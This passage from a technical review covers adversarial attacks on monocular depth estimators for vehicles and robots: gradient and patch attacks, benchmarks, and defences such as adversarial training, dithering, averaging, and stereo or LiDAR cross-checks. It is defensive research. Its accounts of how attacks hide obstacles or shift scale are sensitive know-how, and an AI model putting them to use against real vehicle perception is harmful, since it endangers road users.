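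The attack was probably weak. It followed the gradient of the training loss, which measures how badly the network rebuilds one video frame from another, rather than the gradient of the depth error. It also took few steps, just five at a budget of 4 levels. Zhang and colleagues' twenty-step attack on the depth itself, also with a budget of 16 levels, did far more damage to convolutional networks. A stronger attack might narrow or widen the gap between the architectures.

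Resistance to the attack generally improved when only the camera-motion network was a transformer, although that network is not used to predict depth from a single image. Training with a different camera-motion network may have changed what the depth network learned. But the attack's loss also depends on the camera-motion network, so the apparent improvement may only mean that the attack had less useful gradients.

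The table below compares the least and most affected networks in three studies, by percentage rise in RMSE. The patch and the universal perturbation are from Mathew and colleagues, the attack on the depth loss is from Zhang and colleagues, and the attack on the training loss is from *Transformers in Unsupervised Structure-from-Motion*.

| Attack | Network | Architecture and training | Clean RMSE (m) | Attacked RMSE (m) |
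|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 1.1% of the image | Monodepth2 | convolutional, video | 4.91 | 5.53 |
| Patch, 1.1% of the image | SFM | convolutional, video | 6.17 | 8.81 |
| Universal, 0.05 | SCSFM | convolutional, video | 5.23 | 6.53 |
| Universal, 0.05 | Monodepth2 | convolutional, video | 4.91 | 9.85 |
| Depth loss, 20 steps, 0.063 | ResNet-101 encoder | convolutional, measured depth | 4.70 | 25.25 |
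| Depth loss, 20 steps, 0.063 | ResNet-50 encoder | convolutional, measured depth | 4.17 | 42.27 |
| Training loss, 20 steps, 0.063 | DeiT-base encoder | transformer, video | 13.20 | 18.38 |
| Training loss, 20 steps, 0.063 | ResNet-101 encoder | convolutional, video | 13.30 | 22.38 |

Only rows with the same attack are comparable. The choice of attack makes a much bigger difference than the choice of network, which is a good reason not to combine results from different papers into one ranking.

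The evidence on how patches affect transformers is contradictory. Guesmi and colleagues' *SSAP* patch, which targets a whole object in a street, had slightly more effect on the transformer-based MIMDepth than on Monodepth2. The *SAAM* patch, which targets its own surface in a room, had less effect on MIMDepth than on Monodepth2. A transformer may resist one kind of patch better than the other, but the two studies can't establish that because they used different scenes and losses.

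### DINOv2 under distortion and under attack

Many current estimators build on DINOv2, so its behaviour matters more than that of any network in the table. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested the small version with a depth head on NYUv2, first with ordinary changes to the images and then with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 3 levels.

| Change to the image | Depth RMSE (m) |
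|---|---|
| none | 0.55 |
| mirrored left to right | 0.56 |
| JPEG compression | 0.57 |
| greyscale | 0.59 |
| blur | 0.65 |
| Wiener filter, which smooths away noise | 0.67 |
| rotation | 1.16 |
| PGD, 3 levels | 6.41 |

Converting an image to greyscale barely affects the result, but the attack multiplies the error by almost twelve while changing no colour value by more than about 1 per cent of its range. Most surfaces in a room are only a few metres from the camera, so an RMSE of 6.41 m means the depth map is useless.

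Two other attacks with the same budget also raised the error, PGD with momentum to 6.3 m and SIA to 4.1 m. SIA computes each gradient on a randomly shifted, flipped or otherwise transformed copy of the image.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* reports much less damage on the same dataset. The error of DINOv2-based estimators rose by only about 60 per cent, despite a larger budget of 8 levels. That attack took 10 steps instead of 50 and used the depth head supplied by DINOv2's developers, while Belousov and colleagues trained their own. Neither paper separates the effects of these factors. Because the same family of encoders can look moderately robust in one paper and defenceless in another, comparing different estimators across papers means very little.

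Belousov and colleagues also tested the base and large versions of DINOv2, but only on clean and denoised images. The larger versions were more accurate on clean images, with an RMSE of 0.47 m for the base version and 0.42 m for the large. They ran PGD only on the small version, so it remains unclear whether size also helps against an attack.

The defence tested was denoising, which adds random noise to the image that should mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Even with no attack, heavy denoising added 0.24 m to the RMSE of each of the three versions. This is a 44 per cent rise for the small version and a 57 per cent rise for the large one, but the percentages differ only because the large version had a lower clean error.

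For the small version, these are the RMSE values in metres with each level of denoising. An attacker who knows about the defence can include the denoising step when computing the perturbation, as in the third and fourth rows:

| Attack | No denoising | Light denoising | Heavy denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| PGD | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| PGD through light denoising | 6.2 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
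| PGD through heavy denoising | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| SIA | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

Light denoising barely reduces accuracy on clean images and lessens the damage from ordinary PGD, but it fails completely against an attacker who expects it. Heavy denoising was much more robust. For depth, the attack computed through heavy denoising produced the highest error of any attack against that defence, 1.1 m, which is twice the clean error of the undefended network. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that such attacks are ineffective whatever the defence. Each attack step used a single random draw of noise, and averaging over several draws might make the attack stronger.

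### What about Depth Anything, Depth Pro and the others?

The main attack papers appear to contain no white-box attacks on the best-known current estimators (Depth Anything, UniDepth, Metric3D, Depth Pro, MoGe and Marigold), although individual tests may exist elsewhere. Of these six, only Depth Anything V2 has a clear result from another kind of attack. Kusakabe and colleagues' projector search, which doesn't use gradients, made most of a locker disappear from the small version's depth map.

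The DINOv2 results are the closest substitute. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 recent metric estimators in *What the Averages Hide*, and nine of them use a large DINOv2 encoder or one from its successor, DINOv3. The nine include Metric3D v2, Depth Pro, MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2. It would be surprising if all of them resisted an attack that ruins the small DINOv2 model with a 3-level change in pixel values. But their developers trained them much further on depth data, which could have made them more or less sensitive. Marigold is harder to judge because it adapts an image generator and has no DINOv2 encoder.

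### Robust to ordinary changes

Depth estimators have been studied far more under image changes not designed to cause errors than under adversarial perturbations. Pulfer and colleagues describe image classifiers as "robust but not secure", meaning that random noise or compression rarely changes their predictions but a computed perturbation easily does. The DINOv2 results show the same contrast for depth estimation.

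*RoboDepth* (2023) tested 42 depth models under 18 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and bad weather. Transformers again did better than convolutional networks. Monodepth2 was more robust to corruption when trained on video alone than when trained on stereo pairs or on both. Self-supervised models were less sensitive to lighting changes and motion blur than models trained on measured depth, so the best choice may depend on the corruption.

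Two findings suggest that robustness to attacks is linked to robustness to corrupted images. The transformers that resisted PGD better were also more robust to all 15 kinds of corruption tested. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the texture on the car affected Robustdepth, which was trained on images with simulated bad weather, much less than it affected Monodepth2. Training on varied images may therefore help against some attacks, but DINOv2 shows that it isn't enough.

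### The PDE benchmark

Nugent and colleagues' benchmark, PDE, tests changes to the scene itself, rather than corruptions such as blur, which leave the scene unchanged. They generated 38 scenes by computer, varied the object, camera, material or lighting to produce 13,693 versions, and ran nine estimators on them. None of the nine had trained on scenes from this generator.

For each scene, they calculated the average error over all versions and its instability, which is how much the error varied between versions. They also measured self-consistency, which is how far the prediction moved when the true depth stayed the same.

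Depth Pro had the lowest error under every kind of change, but UniDepthV2 was the most stable overall. MiDaS, ZoeDepth and Marigold had the highest errors and the highest instability. UniDepthV2 and MoGe were the most self-consistent, ahead of Depth Pro.

Changes to the camera disrupted depth predictions surprisingly often. Moving the camera back while zooming in to keep the object the same size made predictions about three times as unstable as changing the lighting did. Rotating the camera about its viewing direction also caused difficulty. In one rotated picture of a fish, Depth Pro predicted that the middle of the body was nearest, although the head was. Thin bars in front of an object caused errors too. Depth Anything V2 predicted that the seat of a chair behind such bars was nearly vertical.

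An estimator that relies heavily on what objects normally look like may give stable results partly because it misses real differences. When Nugent and colleagues added an unusual bump to a desk, UniDepthV2 predicted a flat surface, as on an ordinary desk, while Depth Pro detected the bump but got its size slightly wrong. For a robot that needs to avoid an odd obstacle, missing it could be worse than having a slightly unstable depth map.

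The paper says that a model without enough robustness of this kind is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but it doesn't test this claim, since PDE includes no attacks. Even if the claim is true, a high PDE score does not imply that a model is safe from attack.

### Everyday scenes and the problem of scale

Jiang and colleagues tested their 11 metric estimators on 4,406 unaltered photographs from seven datasets of ordinary indoor and outdoor scenes. They counted an image as failed if the estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth at less than half of its pixels. Seven of the estimators can work with or without the camera's parameters, such as its focal length, so the researchers ran those seven both ways, making 18 evaluations. Failure rates ranged from 7.7 per cent for MoGe-3 with the camera's parameters to 44.0 per cent for Depth Pro without them.

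In 78.8 per cent of the failures, the shape of the scene was right and only its overall scale was wrong. When Jiang and colleagues multiplied each depth map by the single factor that best fitted it to the true depth, 98.3 per cent of the failed images passed. A real system could not make this correction because it would not have the true depth.

Depth Pro can be the most accurate estimator on PDE and the worst on everyday scenes because PDE fits scale, and for some models offset, to the object before computing the error. This removes the mistake that Depth Pro makes most often.

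| Estimator | PDE error | PDE instability | Failed without camera parameters | Failed with camera parameters | Failed after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 1.24 | 0.30 | 44.0% | 31.4% | 0.4% |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 21.6% | 14.4% | 0.1% |
| MoGe (PDE) and MoGe-2 | 1.46 | 0.31 | 20.5% | 8.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Metric3D v2 | 1.70 | 0.29 | not tested | 23.1% | 0.0% |

The figure for Metric3D v2 also depends heavily on one dataset, DIODE, where it failed on 99.9 per cent of the images. It did well on most of the other datasets. The differences among the best estimators are too small to rank them. With camera parameters, the 95 per cent interval is 4.4 to 11.3 per cent for MoGe-3 and 5.0 to 11.4 per cent for MoGe-2.

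Failures also depend on what is in the picture. One dataset shows the same tables with and without objects on them, and 10 of the 11 estimators predicted scale more accurately on average when there were objects. This fits the idea that the estimators need familiar objects or texture to determine size, since an empty table has little of either.

A weak sense of scale could make an attack easier. Suppose an estimator already places a room at 85 per cent of its true distance, which is still within the 80 per cent limit. An attack that makes the room appear another 6 per cent nearer pushes the estimate below that limit. Wong and colleagues produced shifts of about that size on Monodepth2 with a perturbation budget of only 0.002. Nobody has shown that this works on the newer estimators, but scale would be a sensible first target.

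### Searching for the worst viewpoint

A student project at Carnegie Mellon University falls between ordinary changes and attacks. The students searched a 3D scene for camera positions from which an estimator makes large errors, without altering any pixels. They compared random positions, an evolutionary search and a search that follows the gradient of the error with respect to the camera's position and direction. The gradient search was faster and found worse failures.

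Depth Anything V2 performed better than MiDaS on average, with a lower AbsRel and a higher δ1. This agrees with PDE, where Depth Anything V2 also had a lower error and was more stable. However, repeated runs of the search from the same starting point gave different results, and the virtual camera sometimes passed through walls or objects, which caused sudden jumps in the error. Some of the worst viewpoints may therefore be impossible for a real camera. The project provides useful evidence that bad viewpoints exist, but only weak evidence about how often a robot would encounter them.

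### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Input resolution affects almost every comparison. An attacker can change 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image, the size Belousov and colleagues used, and 737,280, nearly five times as many, in the 640-by-384 images of the DDAD test. The same limit of 3 levels per value thus allows a much larger total change in the bigger image. The effect on depth need not be five times as large, because each value may have less influence there. Resizing can also weaken an attack. Shrinking a perturbed image to half its width and height averages neighbouring pixels, so changes with opposite signs partly cancel. *BadPart* ran each network at the highest resolution its developers offered, so its results compare combinations of network and resolution.

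Rescaling can hide an attack on scale, so rescaling only the relative estimators, such as Marigold, favours them over metric ones such as Depth Pro. In the comparison of convolutional networks and transformers, the researchers rescaled every KITTI depth map before computing the RMSE, so the results show which architecture better preserves the shape of a scene under attack, but not which better preserves its scale.

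Diffusion models such as Marigold are hard to attack with gradients, because the attacker has to trace each pixel's influence back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. At the 24 seconds per image that Liu and colleagues report, an attack with 50 steps would take at least 20 minutes, not counting the time to compute gradients. Each run also starts from different random noise, so a perturbation that increases the error in one run may do nothing in the next. If an attack failed, the network might be robust, or the gradients might have been poor. Averaging over several runs would help to distinguish these explanations. An attacker could also compute the perturbation on one of Marigold's faster single-step successors and test whether it transfers to Marigold.

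Researchers also tend to tune an attack on one network and then use it on others. Cheng and colleagues used Monodepth2 and a motion-estimation network to choose two important settings of *BadPart*: the number of random patterns per gradient estimate and the point at which the search leaves a square. Monodepth2 was then the depth estimator most vulnerable to the query-based attack. PlaneDepth looked much more resistant with a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, but at 3 per cent the attack caused an error of 80 m, close to the 83 m caused with full access to the weights. PlaneDepth's good result with the smaller patch was probably due more to the limits of the search than to the network's robustness.

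## What reduces the damage, and at what cost?

A defender can retrain the depth estimator on attacked images, or process each image to weaken the attack before it reaches the estimator. Retraining has given the largest improvements on small self-supervised networks, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Image processing is easier to add to a large pretrained network, but researchers have tested it mostly on faint perturbations, and rarely against an attacker who knows about it. A vehicle can also compare the depth map with other evidence, such as earlier frames or a second sensor.

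### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, a program attacks the current network at every training step and then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error:

minimise, over the weights, the average over images of [the largest loss(f(I + δ), r) within the budget]

This requires a reference depth r, which self-supervised training lacks. Such training learns only from the colour mismatch between a real view and a rebuilt one. If the real view contained the attack, the altered colours would count as a mismatch even where the depth was right.

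Cheng, Liang and colleagues avoid this problem in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023). Cheng also led the 2022 road test and the work on *BadPart*. They cut a car out of a photograph, treat it as a flat board of the car's real size, and paste it into both images of a KITTI stereo pair. Because they choose the board's distance and angle, they can calculate where it belongs in each image. They then attack the car in one image only. The network predicts depth from the attacked image, and the program uses that depth and the other, unattacked image to reconstruct the clean version of the first. The attack therefore affects the loss only by changing the predicted depth.

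KITTI's two cameras are 0.54 m apart. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a board 7 m away shifts by 720 × 0.54 / 7 ≈ 56 pixels between the two images. If the attack makes the network predict 13 m, the program calculates a shift of only 30 pixels and copies colours from points 26 pixels away from the correct ones. The rebuilt car looks distorted, and training adjusts the weights to remove the distortion.

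The training attack may change at most a tenth of the car's pixels, but it doesn't limit how much each one changes. This constraint resembles a patch more closely than the usual limit on perturbation size does. A count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the attack instead uses a penalty that levels off as a pixel's change grows. Changing a heavily altered pixel further adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the search tends to leave pixels unchanged or change them drastically.

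The group compared this with two other ways of training without measured depth. The supervised baseline uses the original network's clean predictions as the reference. The contrastive baseline trains the encoder to produce similar features for clean and attacked images. These are the results for Monodepth2, in metres:

| Test | Original | View synthesis | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
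| Clean KITTI images, RMSE | 4.63 | 4.82 | 4.65 | 6.37 |
| Clean KITTI images, mean error | 2.13 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 3.22 |
| Attack on a tenth of the car's pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.75 |
| Attack on a third of the car's pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 2.65 |
| PGD on the car, budget 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.82 | 1.29 | 6.61 |
| PGD on the car, budget 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 12.74 |
| Mathew and colleagues' patch method | 2.71 | 0.39 | 1.35 | 6.40 |

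The attacked rows give the mean absolute difference from the same network's prediction for the unattacked scene. The group computed each attack on the network it was testing, so the hardened networks faced attacks made for them. (The paper's introduction gives 1.18 m for the supervised baseline instead of 0.94 m, but in the paper's table that figure belongs to a version trained on PGD perturbations.)

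View synthesis reduced the error by a factor of about 24 in the main test and raised the clean RMSE by 4 per cent. On Depthhints, it reduced the error from 3.19 to 0.27 m and raised the clean RMSE by 5 per cent. The supervised baseline lost less accuracy on clean images but gave less protection. Contrastive training made Monodepth2 less accurate on clean images, under PGD and under the patch, which contradicts the paper's statement that every hardened network resisted every attack better than the original.

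The expanded version of the work, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024), reports that giving the supervised baseline real reference depths reduced its error only from 0.94 to 0.75 m. That is still three times the error with view synthesis, so missing depth measurements are not the main obstacle. The group thinks view synthesis does better because it keeps the training procedure that the network's designers had already tuned.

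Adapting an existing network took about 10 hours on one graphics card. Training from scratch took about 70 hours and gave more protection against strong attacks, but the mean error on clean images rose to 2.47 m, 16 per cent above the original.

### How far does the protection extend?

The car used in training was a black SUV, and the network resisted attacks on that car best. These are the errors when the attack could change a tenth of the object's pixels:

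| Object | Original Monodepth2 | After view synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Black SUV, used in training | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
| Blue saloon | 4.26 m | 0.65 m |
| White saloon | 4.26 m | 1.41 m |
| Grey SUV | 6.38 m | 1.57 m |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m |

The training still helped considerably with the other objects, but the error on the barrier was more than six times that on the training car. The obvious next step would be to train on many kinds of object. The group also tried perturbing the street images directly, without pasting in a car. This left an error of 0.82 m on the black SUV, so much of the protection comes from training on the object at varied distances and angles.

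Two results suggest that the attacks did not find the hardened network's worst errors. An altered car computed on the supervised network caused an error of 0.29 m on the view-synthesis network, slightly more than the 0.25 m from an attack computed on that network directly, which should have been the stronger of the two. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is usually stronger, caused an error of only 0.93 m at a budget of 0.1, against 1.53 m for plain PGD. The first difference is small, and ordinary blurring alone caused an error of 0.19 m, so the network may be largely unaffected by the attack. The group's PGD attack took ten steps, so longer searches from several starting points would help to settle this.

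The query-based test was also mild. After 5,000 queries, the original network's error was only 0.92 m, and Cheng and colleagues conclude from this that black-box attacks perform poorly on depth estimation. *BadPart* reached 66 m on the same network, but with a different error measure and 300,000 queries. Resisting 5,000 queries is therefore weak evidence that a hardened network would resist 300,000.

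For a physical test, the group filmed a car carrying the printed patch from the 2022 road test. The original Monodepth2 produces a depth map with a hole where the car should be, and the hardened version fills it in. The result is encouraging, but the paper presents it only in images. Both networks processed the same scene, so the test doesn't show what a patch made specifically for the hardened network would do.

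All the training perturbations lay on the object and were designed to make it look farther away, so the results give little evidence about patches on the road surface or attacks that make a distant object look dangerously close. The group also expects no protection against optical distortions such as a water drop on the lens. The same is probably true of scratched lenses, because their streaks look nothing like the patterns used in training.

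### Masking the parts that matter least

A network that ignores part of the image gives an attacker fewer pixels to use. Hu and Okatani proposed a defence based on this idea in 2019. According to Cheng and colleagues, a second network predicts which pixels matter for depth, and the defence masks out the rest.

The earlier linear example, in which an attack moved the depth by 7.4 m, gives a rough estimate of the mask's benefit. If the mask keeps 36 per cent of the pixels and they have average gradients, the attacker can still move the depth by 2.7 m. The pixels that matter most for depth probably have larger gradients than average, so the real benefit would be smaller. Masking also raises the error on clean images, by 37 per cent on NYUv2 when Hu, Zhang and Okatani kept 36 per cent of the pixels.

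If an attacker ignores the mask when computing a perturbation, any changes to the masked pixels have no effect. An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through both networks and perturb only the pixels the mask leaves visible. The attacker could also target the mask itself. Monodepth depends heavily on the dark edge under a car, so a small perturbation that made the second network mask that edge might remove the car from the depth map, even though the depth estimator was working normally.

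Masking is a poor defence against patches. A patch on the back of a car covers pixels that the estimator needs to judge the car's distance, so a good mask would tend to leave the patch in the image.

### Averaging over small shifts

Adversarial training is hard to apply to estimators built on a large public encoder. Training one already takes a lot of compute, and many developers leave the encoder's weights unchanged so that they can use it for several tasks. Defences that work at test time do not change the weights.

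*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction and runs the encoder on each shifted copy. It then shifts the features back into place and averages them. The scene's features are nearly the same in every copy, but the perturbation's effect varies, so averaging partly cancels it. Shifts of up to three pixels require 7 × 7 = 49 encoder runs per image.

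If the perturbation's effects on the N copies were unrelated, averaging would divide their typical size by √N, or 7 for 49 copies. If they have the same size and an average correlation ρ, the remaining share is

√((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N)

In the paper, correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 across the layers of an image classifier under an attack designed to defeat the defence. For ρ = 0.36, the value in the last layer, the formula gives 0.61, so averaging would remove only about 40 per cent of the effect, and adding more copies would hardly help.

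The depth results are in line with this modest estimate. The attack on two DINOv2-based estimators had a budget of 8 of the 256 levels and took ten steps, on 648 images from NYUv2:

| Encoder | Measure | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | RMSE (m) | 0.396 | 0.645 | 0.564 |
| Base | AbsRel | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.155 |
| Large | RMSE (m) | 0.373 | 0.588 | 0.573 |
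| Large | AbsRel | 0.093 | 0.163 | 0.159 |

Averaging undid about a third of the rise in RMSE on the base encoder and 7 per cent on the large one. The 68.3 per cent recovery in the abstract is for squared relative error on the base encoder. That measure gives extra weight to the largest errors, so the defence probably removes some extreme mistakes and leaves most of the ordinary ones.

The depth table doesn't include clean images with averaging, so it is unknown how much averaging reduces depth accuracy on them. In classification, it didn't reduce clean accuracy. The adaptive tests also covered only classification. For an adversarially trained network, averaging raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent. When the attacker computed gradients through all the shifted copies, accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent, removing about a third of the gain.

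A single good graphics card has enough memory for such attacks, although the paper argues that they are impractical on standard hardware because attacking one 224-by-224 image takes 10.6 GB. Cheng and colleagues used a card with 48 GB. An attacker could also save memory by using a few random shifts at each step. The defender has to process the extra copies for every frame. A graphics card can do this in parallel, but the Jetson board that ran Depth Anything V2 at 0.3 frames per second would need well over two minutes per image to process 49 copies one after another.

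### Dithering and blurring

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov and colleagues use Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which reduces each colour channel to a few shades and passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbours it has not yet processed. With three shades, 0, 0.5 and 1, a pixel of value 0.3 becomes 0.5, and its neighbours become slightly darker to compensate. This scrambles the fine pattern of a perturbation while preserving the image's average brightness. An optional blur then smooths the result.

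They tested a depth estimator with the small DINOv2 encoder on NYUv2, using a budget of 3 of the 256 levels and 50 steps. SIA's randomly transformed copies help it survive image processing. The last column gives the worst result when the attacker also rounds colours while computing the perturbation. All values are RMSE in metres:

| Processing | Clean | PGD | SIA | SIA with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
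| none | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 | not given |
| blur only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| three shades | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| three shades, then blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| five shades | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.96 |

Dithering to three shades with a blur limits the error to about 0.8 m but raises the error on clean images by 24 per cent. Dithering without the blur raises the clean error by only 7 per cent. Both increases are smaller than the 44 per cent caused by the heavy diffusion denoising tested earlier. Most of the benefit doesn't require dithering, though, since a plain blur already reduces the PGD error from 6.41 to 0.74 m.

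The adaptive test is less severe than it looks because the attack, as described, accounts for the rounding but not the blur. Rounding has no useful gradient, since a small change in a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the attacker uses a standard approximation that passes the gradient through the rounding step unchanged. The blur would be easy to include because it has an exact gradient. An attacker who included it would look for broad, smooth changes that survive the blur instead of fine patterns that it removes.

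The results also suggest that the attack was weak. Against three shades and a blur, the informed attacker did slightly worse than the uninformed one. In classification, rounding at every step weakened the attack so much that the undefended network's accuracy rose from 0.4 to 91.6 per cent. The reported 0.79 m is therefore a lower bound on the damage an informed attacker can do, and the true figure could be much higher.

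Many defences that process the input make gradients hard to compute without making the network any less sensitive to perturbations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this effect for image classifiers in 2018 and called it obfuscated gradients. Cheng and colleagues cite that finding as a reason to prefer adversarial training. A query-based attack avoids the problem because it needs no gradients from the network, and *BadPart* reports that existing countermeasures could not stop its patches effectively.

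Neither of these two test-time studies tried a patch on a depth estimator, but there are good reasons to expect less protection against patches. An attacker normally computes a patch to work at many positions and sizes, so a shift of three pixels should hardly affect it. Its strong contrasts can also survive rounding and a moderate blur, much as they survive printing and filming.

### Comparing frames over time

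A moving camera provides evidence about distance that a single image lacks. As a car drives towards a stationary obstacle, the predicted distance should fall by exactly as much as the car has travelled, so software could flag an obstacle whose predicted distance jumps back and forth. But an attack that adds a constant 6 m would pass this check, because the predicted distance would still fall by the right amount.

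The obstacle's growth in the image is a better test because it doesn't depend on the depth map. If the obstacle is h₁ pixels high in one frame and h₂ pixels high after the car has moved s metres closer, its distance in the first frame was

Z = s × h₂ / (h₂ − h₁)

At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 m in a fifth of a second. In that time, the image of a stationary car 1.5 m tall and 20 m away grows from 54 to about 63 pixels in height, and the formula gives a distance of 20 m. A one-pixel error in the measured growth shifts the result by about 2 m, so the check could detect a 6 m error. The check needs a detector that can outline the obstacle reliably, and the obstacle must be stationary or moving at a known speed. It doesn't work in steady traffic, because a car that stays the same distance ahead doesn't grow in the image.

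Simply combining recent frames might make matters worse. In the 2022 road test, a detector using the depth map missed the patched car in about 95 per cent of frames. A majority vote over those frames would usually have marked the road as clear.

Manydepth's network uses several video frames. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, its error was 2.7 m when an attack could change a tenth of the car's pixels, less than half of Monodepth2's. Under PGD with a budget of 0.05, its error was 7.1 m, compared with 4.7 m for Monodepth2. After adversarial training with view synthesis, the two errors fell to 0.3 and 1.3 m. Using several frames can evidently help against some attacks, but it doesn't replace retraining.

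### A second camera

Two cameras a distance B apart measure depth by triangulation, as Z = f · B / d, where f is the focal length and d is the shift of a point between the two images. A pattern that makes a single-image network mistake a car for open road would not obviously change that shift. But the software must still match points in the left image to points in the right, and an attacker can interfere with that matching.

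In September 2026, researchers showed that repeating patterns can make stereo cameras misjudge the distance to an obstacle. With KITTI's cameras, an obstacle at 20 m shifts by 19.4 pixels between the two images. If its surface repeats every 5 pixels, a match that is off by one repeat looks just as good as the correct one. The measured shift is then 14.4 or 24.4 pixels, and the obstacle appears to be at 27 or 16 m. Designers of stereo systems know this problem because ordinary fences and railings can also cause it. Edges or other unique details can help to resolve it, but an attacker can still exploit it without knowing any network's weights.

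Stereo networks are also sensitive to faint perturbations, as *Test-Time Defense* shows with attacks on PSMNet. At a budget of 0.002, PGD made the disparity clearly wrong at 39 per cent of pixels, and at 0.02 it did so at nearly all of them. Averaging over small image shifts reduced the mean error at 0.002 from 6.8 to 3.8 pixels. Randomized smoothing, an older defence that averages predictions over random noise, reduced it to 2.7 pixels. It also did better at 0.005, but averaging over shifts did better at 0.01 and 0.02.

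A second camera therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. A pattern that shifts the depth estimates of both a single-image network and a stereo matcher in the same direction would be harder to design than one that fools only one of them. If only one fails, the vehicle can act on the disagreement, but it may not be able to determine which estimate is wrong, as with the commercial stereo camera that reported a surface 2 m away after He and colleagues had scratched one of its lenses.

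### LiDAR and radar

LiDAR and radar measure distance from their own signals, so a printed pattern that misleads a camera need not affect them. Even sparse measurements could reveal a large error. The pedestrian in the earlier example, 10 m from the camera, fills about 4,400 pixels. If LiDAR covers 5 per cent of the image, as in KITTI, about 220 of its points fall on that person. At 40 m, only about 14 do. At either distance, a depth map that shows empty road where the person is standing would conflict with all of those points.

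Small errors are harder to detect because the depth estimator makes errors even without an attack. Monodepth2's average relative error on clean KITTI images is about 10 per cent. A check that tolerates twice that error, to avoid constant false alarms, would accept a car at 20 m that appears at 24 m. An attacker who knows the tolerance can keep the error just below it. If the vehicle brakes whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can also cause needless braking by exceeding the tolerance.

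LiDAR can also be deceived. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used false signals or specially shaped objects, some against systems that combine LiDAR with cameras. To fool both sensors, an attacker would have to keep the two deceptions consistent as the vehicle moves, which is much harder than sticking a patch on a car. The main road and model-car tests on depth estimators included neither LiDAR nor radar as a check, so they don't show how often either would have prevented a wrong decision. Adding either sensor also loses part of the cost saving that makes single-image depth estimation attractive.

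### Is there a proven limit on the error?

None of the defences tested above has a proven bound on the depth error for any perturbation budget. Such a bound would hold against every perturbation within the budget. The tests measured only the error that particular attacks caused, and a better attack could cause more.

Randomized smoothing can provide such a guarantee for classifiers, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019. The same mathematics applies to any output with a fixed range, so it can at least indicate how strong a bound for depth would be. Let p̄ be the predicted depth at one pixel, averaged over images with random normal noise of standard deviation σ, and let M be the largest depth the network can predict. For a perturbation δ of length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared values, the attacked average always lies between

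M × Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄ / M) − ‖δ‖ / σ) and M × Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄ / M) + ‖δ‖ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose p̄ = 20 m, M = 80 m and σ = 0.25, which is already heavy noise. On Monodepth2's input, a budget of 0.002 allows a perturbation of length 0.002 × 607 ≈ 1.2. The formula then guarantees only that the prediction lies between roughly 0 and 80 m, which was already known. To guarantee that the prediction stays below 22 m, the perturbation's length must not exceed 0.019. Spread over the whole image, that is less than a hundredth of one brightness level per value, far smaller than the smallest change an image file can store.

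A patch that changes 1 per cent of the values by up to 1 can produce a perturbation of length about 61, so the guarantee is useless for patches too. Other techniques may give tighter bounds, particularly for patches, because a defense can rely on most of the image being unaltered. Even a tight bound would only keep the prediction close to the clean image's prediction, which may itself be wrong.
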